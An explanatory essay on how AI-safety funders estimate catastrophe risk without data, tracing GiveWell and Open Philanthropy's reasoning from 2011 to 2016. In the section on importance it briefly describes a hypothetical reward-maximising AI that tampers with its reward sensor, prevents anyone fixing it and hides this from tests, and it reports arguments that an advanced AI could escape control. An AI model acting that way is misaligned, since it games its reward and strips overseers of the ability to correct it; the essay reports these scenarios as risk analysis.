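# How philanthropists judge the risk of AI catastrophe when there is little evidence

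## What has to be estimated, and why past data do not settle it

A small number of philanthropic funders pay for work intended to prevent an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from artificial intelligence on a global scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity. They support technical research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, work on security and policy, and the training of people for these jobs. A $10 million grant to a new safety laboratory, for example, is worth making only if a catastrophe is likely enough, bad enough and preventable enough that the money would do more good there than elsewhere. No such catastrophe has happened, so funders have no record of past cases from which to estimate any of these three things.

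The largest of the funders, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives the criteria by which it chose causes: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others do about it) and tractability (whether a funder's money could bring real progress). Anyone can more or less look up how neglected a problem is, but importance and tractability have to be estimated when the problem is a disaster without precedent.

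The sums that depend on such estimates have grown quickly. Coefficient Giving recommends grants mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures held about $10 billion in late 2025, according to Observer. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and are on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. One grant of up to $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Another established donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. For comparison, the Alignment Project, a British government fund with corporate partners, had about £27 million for some 60 projects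 in February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Much more philanthropic money may follow. The co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, though to charity at large and not to AI safety in particular. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's own wealth also depends on AI, in which case a crash in AI valuations would shrink the safety budget too.

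### Probabilities without frequencies

A few terms recur whenever funders argue about these numbers.

A *subjective probability* is a number for how strongly someone expects an event, whether or not there are past frequencies to base it on. A juror may be 90% sure that the defendant did it, though the trial will happen only once. A *reference class* is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar enough to supply a base rate. A forecaster judging whether a new restaurant will survive might use all restaurants that opened in the same city in the last ten years. *Expected value* is the sum of all outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability, so a project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 50,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 lives. A funder who goes by expected value will accept many failures for a few large successes, an approach that Open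 Philanthropy calls hits-based giving.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If it rains on about three in ten of the days to which a forecaster gave 30%, the forecaster is well calibrated. A *scoring rule* grades forecasts once the outcomes are in. The most common one, the Brier score, is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

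Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Someone who gives a 20% chance of rain scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the day stays dry and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it rains. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The rule rewards honesty because a forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

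The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, and the disaster does not happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and practically zero, a difference too small to notice once a handful of ordinary questions are scored as well, although the two forecasts would recommend very different budgets. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, separates them sharply, but only if the disaster occurs. This is one reason for the objection that nobody can check a forecast of human extinction from AI.

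### A rate for asteroids, none for AI

Asteroid impact is a useful comparison because it is also rare and potentially catastrophic, but astronomers can calculate how often it happens. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) did this for objects of 140 metres and more, which are large enough to devastate a region. They drew five million simulated objects from a model of the near-Earth population and used an established NASA service to follow each one's orbit for 150 years. Three hit the Earth in those 750 million object-years, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real objects of this size by mid-2023, an estimated 46% of the total, so about 22,800 should exist. Multiplying that total by the chance per object gives roughly 9 impacts in 100,000 years, or one every 11,000 years.

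The estimate rests on only three hits; two would have given 6 in 100,000 years, and four would have given 12. But it is broadly in line with other published estimates. Since 1941 these have ranged from about 1 to 50 in 100,000 years, with most much closer together, even though the catalogue of known objects has grown enormously over that time. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the asteroids still undiscovered are probably "known unknowns", on orbits like those of the asteroids already found. The Moon's craters provide a separate check, because there are no oceans, wind or plate tectonics to erase them. The third chapter of *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061* (2022) gives the resulting frequencies by size: a 1-kilometre object strikes about every million years, and a 10-kilometre object, the threshold for the extinction of species, every few hundred million years.

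AI has no record of past events comparable to the lunar craters. The systems that worry funders do not exist yet, and by the time they do, the companies building them and the rules governing them may be quite different. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that deaths from AI so far are too few to show a trend, and that counting them would in any case describe only today's technology.

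Even a long record may not tell us enough about the most extreme events, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers had catalogued over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a power law: with every tenfold rise in deaths, the chance of an attack at least that deadly falls by a constant factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation needs seven more. Over that distance, a slope steeper by just 0.1 cuts the estimate fivefold, and the measured slope varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Extrapolation for AI has a more basic problem. Small and large asteroids obey the same physics, but people disagree about whether an AI system that breaks into a company's servers and one that could kill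 billions belong on the same curve at all.

So the estimates come from judgement. Someone who does not know the population of Tanzania still knows that it is between ten thousand and a few billion, but the probability of extinction has no such obvious lower limit. In one survey that titotal cites, AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

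*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a lack of data is no reason to refuse to use numbers. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. It adds that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from the qualitative judgement of experts, and that when a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options. This seems right, since a funder who declines to estimate the risk still spends the money on something, and so acts as if the risk were low. But the argument only justifies using rough numbers and doesn't make them more accurate, and the *Challenger* engineers had the advantage of a machine they could examine.

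### Survivors and their records

Humanity has survived so far, and it is tempting to count this as evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to record the opposite. Let P be the true probability of some catastrophe during a past period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Given that people are here to ask, the probability that the catastrophe took place is

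PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this comes to about 9%. Survivors who took their history at face value would put the risk at 9% when it was 50%, too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, that factor grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly have ended the species.

Philosophers dispute this. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that no one could discover an extinction in their own past but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. The dispute matters most for natural hazards with long records, which are the main concern of the 2010 paper. It matters little for AI, because a few years of experience with capable systems would offer little reassurance under either view. The problem of scoring forecasts still applies to AI,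 because if a forecaster puts extinction at one in a million and it happens, no one will be alive to mark the forecast wrong.

### One figure, several questions

The asteroid rate is also convenient because it doesn't depend on what people do, although the harm asteroids cause does. A spacecraft has already nudged an asteroid moon about 150 metres across, and with years of warning a similar mission might prevent an impact. Evacuation could also save many lives, and Nugent and colleagues note that estimates of fatalities often leave out such reactions. With AI, the risk depends on what people do at every stage, from deciding to build a system to trying to contain it. A forecast of 5% might therefore mean 5% if everyone carries on as now, or 5% after all the precautions that the forecaster expects people to take. A forecast may even be low because the forecaster expects funders to keep paying.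 A funder needs to know how much a grant would change the risk, and neither kind of forecast shows that by itself.

Estimates also differ in which events they cover, so two forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten may have different events in mind. Open Philanthropy uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that endanger billions of people and "existential risk" for the narrower set that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. That narrower set includes human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which could leave everyone alive, for instance under a totalitarian regime that never ends. A pandemic that killed a quarter of humanity would be a global catastrophe but quite possibly not an existential one.

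They may also have different periods in mind. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 9.5% over a century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists confusing cumulative risk with the risk in a given period among the errors that inflate the case for preventing existential catastrophe. The other two are neglecting background risk and neglecting how populations grow or shrink. Both factors affect how much a catastrophe would destroy, which makes severity as uncertain as probability. Suppose that humanity gets through this century. If every later century brings a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more on average; if the risk is 1%, it can expect to survive ninety-nine. Getting through this century is then worth about 25 times as much in the second case, assuming that each later century has the same number of people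 living equally well. A funder who counts only people alive today doesn't need to estimate future centuries, but must still estimate whether the catastrophe would kill millions or billions.

### When the model behind the number is wrong

Suppose, finally, that someone does produce a careful model, and that it yields a reassuringly small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe *given that the argument is sound*. With C for the catastrophe, S for a sound argument and F for one with a serious flaw, the funder needs

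P(C) = P(S) × P(C|S) + P(F) × P(C|F)

Suppose the model's estimate is one in a million, the chance that the model is wrong is 1%, and the risk if it is wrong is also 1%. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.99, or just under one in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The total is about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the model's own estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the model more precise would change the total little.

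Ord and colleagues use retractions from biomedical journals to set a lower bound on how often serious arguments fail. A statistical estimate suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny of the best ones. Errors can occur in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that omitted radioactive heating, which was then unknown.

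Particle colliders are the closest parallel to an existential risk assessment. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of creating a form of matter that would consume the planet below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would make a 0.3% chance of error overall, far larger than the estimated risk. It did contain an error, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for observer selection. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed and fixed this. Their corrected figure was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, but nobody knew in advance that the flaw was harmless. For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of odds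 below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but no chain of human reasoning is reliable enough to support that figure.

One remedy is to combine independent arguments, so that a second still holds if the first fails. The physicists who assessed the risk of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three. The correction should also have a limit. More uncertainty does not always mean more risk; it raises the estimate here only because a figure so close to zero has almost no room to fall. The result also depends on P(C|F), for which people tend to choose a number that merely sounds modest. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is around 1 in 14,000.

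*Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that the stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are mostly not tiny, in reply to the worry that a minute chance of a large enough disaster could justify anything. Ord and colleagues say that model error hardly matters when the stated probability is already moderate, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds only if the argument behind the probability is almost certainly sound, and no argument about machines that do not exist yet is that secure. If a model gives 10% and a funder thinks it as likely wrong as right, the total risk depends heavily on the risk if the model is wrong, which the funder has no model to estimate. If that risk is 0.1%, the total is about 5%; if it is 30%, the total is 20%.

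## How GiveWell and Open Philanthropy went from doubting the cause to funding it, 2011 to 2016

Holden Karnofsky worried that a shaky model can make a charity look too good, as well as making a disaster look too unlikely, which was the worry of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few to donors. In those years it recommended mostly global health charities. He kept meeting people who thought that the best charities must be those working to prevent human extinction, because with so much at stake any imaginable chance of success would be enough. In 2011 he published a general reply to this kind of reasoning, and in 2012 a long criticism of one such charity. Yet in 2016 he made AI risk a priority of Open Philanthropy, which had started as a project within GiveWell. No AI catastrophe had happened in between, so data on catastrophes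 can't have changed his mind.

In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that AI brought enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he doubted that donors could do much good by giving to the Singularity Institute, a small charity that wanted to make future AI systems safe. He said he would keep learning about the field and could change his mind in either direction.

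### Shrinking an estimate towards the ordinary

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) is Karnofsky's reply to donors who multiply a few rough guesses together and give to whichever charity scores highest. He compares them to someone who chooses a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, simply because the new one's average is higher. Most people would rightly trust the older restaurant more.

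His remedy is to start from a prior, meaning what one would expect of a donation before seeing the estimate, and to let a rough estimate shift that expectation less than a careful one. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjusted value is an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

Adjusted value = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

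Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and x and e are the estimate and its standard error. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post.

Suppose that donations do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a back-of-the-envelope estimate for one charity is 1,000 units per dollar. If the standard error of the estimate is also 1,000, the adjusted value is (1 + 0.001) / (1 + 0.000001), or about 1.001, and the donor should treat the charity as average. If someone has measured the charity's effect carefully enough to reduce the standard error to 10, the adjusted value is (1 + 10) / (1 + 0.01), or about 10.9.

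Karnofsky went further by assuming that larger claims come with larger errors. If the prior mean is 0, its standard deviation is still 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so above 1, the more a charity claims, the lower its adjusted value. Karnofsky used this against a thought experiment known as Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. A victim who gives the threat a 0.01% chance of being real must still pay if the number is large enough. Under Karnofsky's formula, raising the number gives the victim less reason to pay.

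In the comments, Toby Ord mentioned his work with colleagues on handling model error, and Karnofsky replied that it used a method he was arguing against. He thought a big enough payoff would always outweigh a discount of 90% or 99.99% for the chance that a claim is wrong, however cautious the discount looked. Ord answered that his method was consistent with Bayesian probability but didn't assume a bell curve, which he considered the wrong shape for such cases.

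A follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, examines what happens when several independent estimates agree. If K estimates all equal X, each with a standard error of X, the adjusted value is KX/(X² + K). Its maximum is half the square root of K, which is 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four and 5 with a hundred. So when information is poor, a donor gains more by checking a charity from a new angle than by finding one with a higher estimated value. But the angles have to be independent, and Karnofsky noted that formal cost-effectiveness estimates tend to share data and simplifications.

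### A prior that decides the answer in advance

The measurement was 1,000, give or take 10, so the figure of 10.9 is almost 99 standard errors below the measurement and nearly ten standard deviations above the average donation. Both the prior and the measurement make that figure practically impossible, and a sensible person who arrived at it would suspect that one of them was wrong.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, made this kind of objection in the comments on the follow-up. A normal distribution has thin tails, so it assigns almost no probability to extreme values. A charity 4 standard deviations above the median should turn up once in tens of thousands of cases, and one at 7 standard deviations once in hundreds of billions. But vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and smallpox has been eradicated.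 Someone who held the normal prior could never believe this, even in hindsight, because a hoax would always seem more likely.

Shulman also argued that the prior leads to what he called the Charity Doomsday Argument. If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, then some efforts to protect it, such as tracking large asteroids, have been immensely cost-effective. The prior rules out immensely cost-effective charities, so it implies that humanity has no reasonable chance of such a future. An opinion about charities should not be enough to establish that.

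Karnofsky conceded that a normal prior was unreasonable for a quantity like lives saved, and said that a lognormal one, in which the logarithm follows the bell curve, would support his argument equally well. The lognormal prior gives quite different numbers. For the earlier claim of 1,000, the prior is centered at 0 on a scale of powers of ten and the estimate at 3. If both have a typical spread of a factor of ten, they get equal weight, and the central value is 10 to the power of 1.5, or about 32. If the estimate's typical error is instead a factor of 1,000, the central value falls to about 2. Ord and Shulman thought even the lognormal tail was too thin for the historical record. Ord cited smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution, which raised harvests in poor countries. Karnofsky believed his broad conclusion would hold for any reasonable prior in which the probability of an impact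 of at least X falls faster than X rises, but admitted he had not proved it.

None of this refutes the principle of adjusting estimates, which Ord agreed with, but somebody has to choose the prior. Karnofsky's model was BeerAdvocate, a website that starts every beer off with ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score. He recalled that when the site reduced the number of imaginary reviews, lesser-known beers overtook the mainstream ones. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows the average effect of work to prevent extinction. Karnofsky made much the same point and concluded that intuition often sets a prior better than a formula does.

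GiveWell still uses a milder form of the idea. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, a problem decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's post as a previously proposed solution. According to GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, staff mostly deal with the problem by marking down a model's key inputs one by one.

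Amodei also commented in 2011, saying he doubted that he would ever have to choose in practice between a charity that reduces existential risk and one that fights poverty. He thought most of the proposed dangers were poorly understood and far off, and the ones he took seriously were mainly asteroids and nuclear war. Within five years he was one of Karnofsky's closest advisers on AI.

### The case against the Singularity Institute

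The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued roughly that an AI far more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, and that nobody could stop it. The Institute thought almost any goal would be fatal unless the AI's designers took great care, so researchers should work out a theory of safe, or "Friendly", goals before anyone built such a system.

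In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He thought its plan was dangerous even if carried out as intended. He imagined the Institute building its AI, believing it had an airtight argument that the goal was safe, and having 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster when the AI was switched on at over 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He acknowledged that he had no tight argument for this figure.

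He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but doesn't drive the car. An advanced AI could likewise be a "tool" that works out which action would best achieve a goal and shows its reasoning, whereas an "agent" would take the action itself. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, Karnofsky thought people should picture advanced AI that way by default. He had already discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, then a major donor to the Institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published.

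In the discussion under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reply from the Institute's side argued that designing a safe tool isn't much easier than designing a safe agent, even if a tool sounds safer in English. A system administrator said that in his own job he writes a program to answer a question, and once the answers are reliable he lets it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same, first selling language models that answered questions, then connecting them to browsers and command lines and selling them as agents.

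Karnofsky's remaining complaints were about the Institute as an organisation. It had several traits that he associated with ineffective charities, and he suspected that withholding money would help its mission more than giving. He again rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that prominent people at the Institute rejected it too. But he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to investigate it further. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and accepted many of the complaints, especially those about past competence, though in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* he defended the Institute as an important place to give. By 2015 he was a research analyst at GiveWell, and he later wrote much of the background research for the 2016 decision.

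### One chain of reasoning or many

In a 2014 essay for GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky restated without the algebra his distrust of single estimates. He distinguished two ways of reaching a decision. In *sequence thinking*, a person breaks the decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each and accepts whatever the guesses together imply. In *cluster thinking*, the person looks at the decision from many angles and limits the weight of each, so that no single argument can settle the matter just because the payoff it implies is enormous.

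An argument for a research grant might run as follows: powerful AI will probably come, it could escape control, extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, and the grant would reduce the risk by a minute amount, so the grant would do a million times as much good as malaria nets. A sequence thinker who finds each step plausible would make the grant, even after allowing a 99% chance that at least one step is wrong. A cluster thinker would treat the argument as one consideration and weigh it with others, such as whether the organisation has achieved anything and what experts outside its circle think of the problem.

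Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for decisions, though he valued sequence thinking for discovering and discussing ideas. Cluster thinking has no rule for how much weight to give each angle, so people can adjust the weights until they get the answer they wanted. They may also let several familiar arguments outweigh an unfamiliar one that is correct.

### The first formal look, in 2015

By then GiveWell's wider project was called Open Philanthropy, and its staff had spent several years talking to people about AI. Its August 2015 write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, lists meetings with Tallinn and the Institute, and conversations with the computer scientists Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Thomas Dietterich. Open Philanthropy called it a shallow investigation.

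GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives no probability of catastrophe. It explains why control of advanced AI might fail, starting from the observation that humans' modest advantage in intelligence over other animals has left many species dependent on human decisions. It also lists substantial uncertainties about when advanced AI would arrive, whether narrower systems would change the world first, whether advanced AI would act as an agent, and how fast it would pass from below human ability to above it. GiveWell concluded that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausibility and very large stakes, favoured preparing. This is rather close to the reasoning Karnofsky had spent years resisting, and it depends mostly on the judgement that the risk is plausible.

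Some of the evidence was sociological. In early 2015 many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial, and a document linked to it mentioned loss of control. GiveWell wasn't sure whether the signatories meant to endorse that concern. If they did, GiveWell reasoned, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they hadn't thought about it, people well placed to examine the problem were neglecting it, which was also a reason for concern. Neglect may well be a reason to fund research, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, and GiveWell's write-up doesn't separate the two. GiveWell did look for good arguments that the risk wasn't worth preparing for. It contacted senior computer scientists and attended a conference, but found most objections unconvincing because many attacked a weaker claim, such as that machines would develop negative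 emotions.

### A 10% chance within 20 years

In two long posts in 2016, Karnofsky announced the decision to make AI a major priority. One of them, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), deals with timing. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added three more concrete tests and counted AI as transformative if it met any of them. The first is AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. The second is AI that can do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or most of the world's wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers. The third is an AI technology, perhaps in surveillance or weapons, that drives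 such a transition itself.

He estimated the probability of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more.

Surveys gave Karnofsky little help in judging when advanced AI might arrive. In the survey he considered most useful, leading AI researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance that machines could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024, but he suspected that they were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Extrapolation was little help either, because knowing when computers would match the brain's processing power doesn't show when anyone will know how to program them.

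He relied most on three friends who worked in machine learning: Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers listed the abilities that AI still lacked and considered how researchers might develop each one. The list wasn't obviously long, many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, their views suggested a probability of 10% or more.

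AI could progress quickly if a few general methods are enough for all intellectual skills, but progress will be slow and piecemeal if each skill needs its own algorithm. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both possibilities, but that recent results slightly favoured general methods. The best error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Both successes used deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data.

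Critics told Karnofsky that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. He answered with a historical review by Muehlhauser, which he read as showing one clear period of overconfidence, ending in the mid-1970s, and fairly cautious forecasts since. A single bad period is weak evidence against later forecasters. But he also admitted a substantial chance that Open Philanthropy would have believed the early forecasts had it existed then. This admission deserves more weight than he gave it, because his method was to ask well-informed enthusiasts, and he might well have believed them in the one clear period when they were badly wrong.

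Others said that such an extreme development needs unusually strong evidence. Karnofsky agreed up to a point, but pointed out that two such transitions had happened in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. A rate of two in 10,000 years implies about a 0.4% chance of a transition in any 20-year period, while one in 300 years implies nearly 7%. Karnofsky added that each transition had sped up innovation and so arguably made the next one more likely. The reference class can therefore support almost any estimate between a negligible one and one close to his own.

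He knew this might look like the argument he had rejected in 2011, and he explained why he thought it was different. He still held that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is no reason to call it reasonably high. But Open Philanthropy had investigated the question at length and could have arrived at a lower probability, for instance if his advisers had found a longer and more varied list of obstacles. He also believed he could tell 10% from 5%. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. An estimate that an investigation could have changed does differ from one given merely to show open-mindedness. But most of the investigation consisted of private conversations, and he accepted that outsiders would have little reason to find it convincing.

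### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky then applied the three criteria Open Philanthropy used for every cause. To judge importance, he compared AI with the organization's work on American policy, where the best imaginable reforms might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Accounting for a 10% chance of transformative AI divides the stakes by ten, but he thought the stakes were large enough to make up for this.

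He separated misuse, in which someone uses powerful AI to do harm, from accidents, in which a system causes harm that nobody intended. In one example, an accident might begin with a system trained to maximise a numerical reward. If it becomes capable enough, it may learn that the surest way to get a high reward is to tamper with the sensor that reports it and then stop anyone from fixing the sensor. Tests might never reveal this behaviour, because it appears only when the system has enough skill and access to the world.

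Karnofsky's impression was that the overall likelihood of a global catastrophe of this sort was not high, allowing for the precautions he expected people to take, but that it might be high enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He gave no number, and his wording fits a wide range of risks. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving in the period. The risk is 0.5% if one arrival in 20 would end in catastrophe, and 0.01% if one in 1,000 would. Both fit his description, but a funder might spend very different amounts on them. He reported that the people he spoke to differed enormously on the likelihood of catastrophe and that his own view might change significantly within a year.

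Karnofsky had stronger evidence that the cause was neglected. The Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each spent about $1 million a year, and the largest donation had been $10 million from Elon Musk. Companies were spending far more on AI itself, but few researchers had any professional incentive to work on its dangers. Karnofsky acknowledged that the big laboratories might eventually do all the necessary work themselves, which would make Open Philanthropy's grants redundant.

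Tractability had been Karnofsky's main reservation for years. He used to believe that by the time transformative AI arrived, its methods would have changed so much that earlier safety research would be useless. A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened this objection, because present methods might still be in use when it came. The 10% forecast therefore made the problem more urgent and today's research more relevant. His advisers had also convinced him that there were concrete problems to work on in any case, such as getting a system to learn what people value or to detect when its surroundings have changed. Growing a field also takes decades, which suits a patient funder. Karnofsky said that without the forecast, AI would probably have remained one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but with a lower priority.

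Much of the post covers his reservations. Besides the limits of the forecast and the chance that accidents would prove easy to prevent, he worried about an echo chamber, since his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers) already agreed with him. He thought publicity could do harm by causing premature regulation or turning AI researchers against the subject. To test his views, Open Philanthropy requested 35 conversations with AI researchers, looking especially for sceptics, and had held 25 by the time he wrote. It met less strong scepticism than it expected. But several prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question, so their lack of opposition only mildly supports his views.

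### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky called the cause a risk worth taking despite all these doubts, which a reader of the 2011 post might have expected to end in a refusal. He appealed to hits-based giving, an approach he had described in an essay earlier in 2016. A funder who follows it behaves somewhat like a venture capitalist. If one grant in 20 does 100 times as much good as its money would do elsewhere, and the other 19 do nothing, the portfolio still does five times as much.

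This works only if some donations are vastly better than average. The thin-tailed prior of 2011 rules out such donations, and Shulman objected to it because history contains them. Karnofsky could reconcile the two positions by saying that an estimate of 1,000 still needs good evidence, but that a funder should look for projects that might deserve one. Proven charities made sense for the individual donors GiveWell advised, but a foundation with its own staff and billions to spend over decades could afford to investigate odd ideas and lose money on many of them. Open Philanthropy also kept its other causes, under a policy it called worldview diversification. At first it committed more senior staff time than money to AI, but by 2017 it was ready to make a large grant to OpenAI.

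One worry about hits-based giving is that it can excuse any failure. If one grant in 20 is a hit, a competent funder will see 20 failures in a row about 36% of the time, and 50 in a row about 8% of the time. If hits are as rare as one in 1,000, nobody will make enough grants in a career to learn whether they can pick them. An incompetent funder with no hits can also explain its failures by saying that hits are rare. Venture capitalists eventually have to show their investors a return, but a foundation with one main donor faces no such test.

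Grants to reduce AI risk are even harder to judge, because success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen. If transformative AI arrives without a disaster, the grants may have prevented one, or there may never have been one to prevent. A funder can still check smaller claims, such as whether the researchers it paid produced work that others use. Karnofsky promised a formal review after about a year, and he put his reasons and doubts in writing, which at least makes them harder to revise later.

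### What changed his mind, and the forecast ten years on

Karnofsky had considered the stakes enormous since 2010, so his change of view had other causes. Deep learning had progressed quickly, and people he trusted told him that few obstacles might remain. They also gave him examples of useful research. Prominent scientists had begun to treat the subject as respectable. He was also now considering whether to help build a research field, rather than whether to support one charity with a risky plan. A field could be worth building even if particular projects failed.

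Karnofsky's use of several lines of evidence was an improvement on a single chain of reasoning by the standard of cluster thinking, but those lines were less independent than they look. The researchers in the surveys, the signatories of the open letter and his own advisers had all watched the same few years of deep learning. In the model he used in 2011, agreement among estimates counts for much less when they share a source. Most of the evidence also concerned when transformative AI might arrive, and much less of it supported the further claim that its arrival could lead to a catastrophe.

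The forecast runs until 2036, and half the period has passed. As of October 2026 no AI system meets his tests, because people still direct scientific research and AI doesn't do most of the world's paid work. But researchers have overcome the obstacles he thought might slow progress. He thought unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might turn out to be very difficult. Large language models now learn mostly in a closely related way, by predicting the next word in huge amounts of ordinary text. He also described logical reasoning as hard to combine with deep learning, and it has become a strength of the leading models. Meat grown from cells is still nowhere near competing with ordinary meat, so he seems to have ranked the prospects of AI and cell-grown meat correctly.

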